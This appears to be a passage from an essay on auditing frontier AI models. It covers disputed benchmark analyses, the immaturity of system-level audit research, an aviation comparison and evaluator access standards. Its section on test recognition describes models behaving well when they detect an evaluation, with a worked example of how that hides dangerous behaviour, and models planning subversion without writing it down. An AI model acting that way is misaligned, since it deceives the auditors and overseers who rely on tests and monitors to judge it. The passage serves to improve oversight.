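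Competent auditors can also interpret the same data differently. METR based its estimate for Anthropic on an index of benchmark scores, and found that the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. One auditor could honestly report that progress had barely accelerated, and another that its rate had nearly tripled. Until the field agrees on a method, an accreditation body would have no good basis for failing either auditor.

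Research on how to audit complete AI systems is also young. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) searched 4,259 documents for audits that examine how an AI model works with the software, people and other systems around it, and found 58. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed or discussed an approach without applying an existing one, and the proposals contained more than 28 different approaches. The search was in November 2024, so it misses two years of work, and only 29 percent of the documents dealt with general-purpose, generative or similar AI.

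Aviation has a mature auditing system. Davis and colleagues explain that independent auditors follow a recognized standard and test the whole aircraft for faults that arise only in the complete system. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, happened partly because updated control software went into service without adequate review and pilots lacked training to deal with its errors. A test of the software alone could have missed the lack of training.

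AI evaluators have begun to write standards for their own working conditions. Transluce will describe the limits on its pilot using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. That will help readers compare one assessor's access with another's, though they will still need a way to compare the tests.

### When a model recognizes a test

AI models, like hospital staff during an accreditation survey, can behave differently when observed. According to Apollo Research, work by Apollo and OpenAI has shown that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behavior. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, the auditor learns little about how it will behave with customers.

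A model that recognizes tests can greatly weaken an audit. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 ordinary tasks, and an auditor gives it 3,000 test tasks. If the model can't tell tests from real work, the auditor has only about a 5 percent chance of seeing no dangerous behavior. If it recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, only 300 tests can reveal the behavior, and the chance of seeing none rises to about 74 percent. The auditor would probably give this model the same good report as a safe one. Running more tests helps only if the model fails to recognize some of them.

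Access to the model's reasoning can help, because many models write out a chain of thought before they act, and it may include a remark that a task looks like a test. Transluce will be able to read the raw chains of thought. Apollo will assess whether a model's reasoning about subversion would be detectable, because a model might plan without writing its plan down.

Auditors can also study what models did during real work, which gives the models fewer cues that they are being tested. Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, include access to behavior that OpenAI's monitoring systems flagged. An assessor who saw only those cases couldn't find failures the monitors missed, just as a hospital that logs only the patients its triage tool marked "see now" can't find urgent cases the tool overlooked. METR's assignment at OpenAI partly avoids this problem, because METR can search the training run's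 records itself for failures that the monitors didn't flag.
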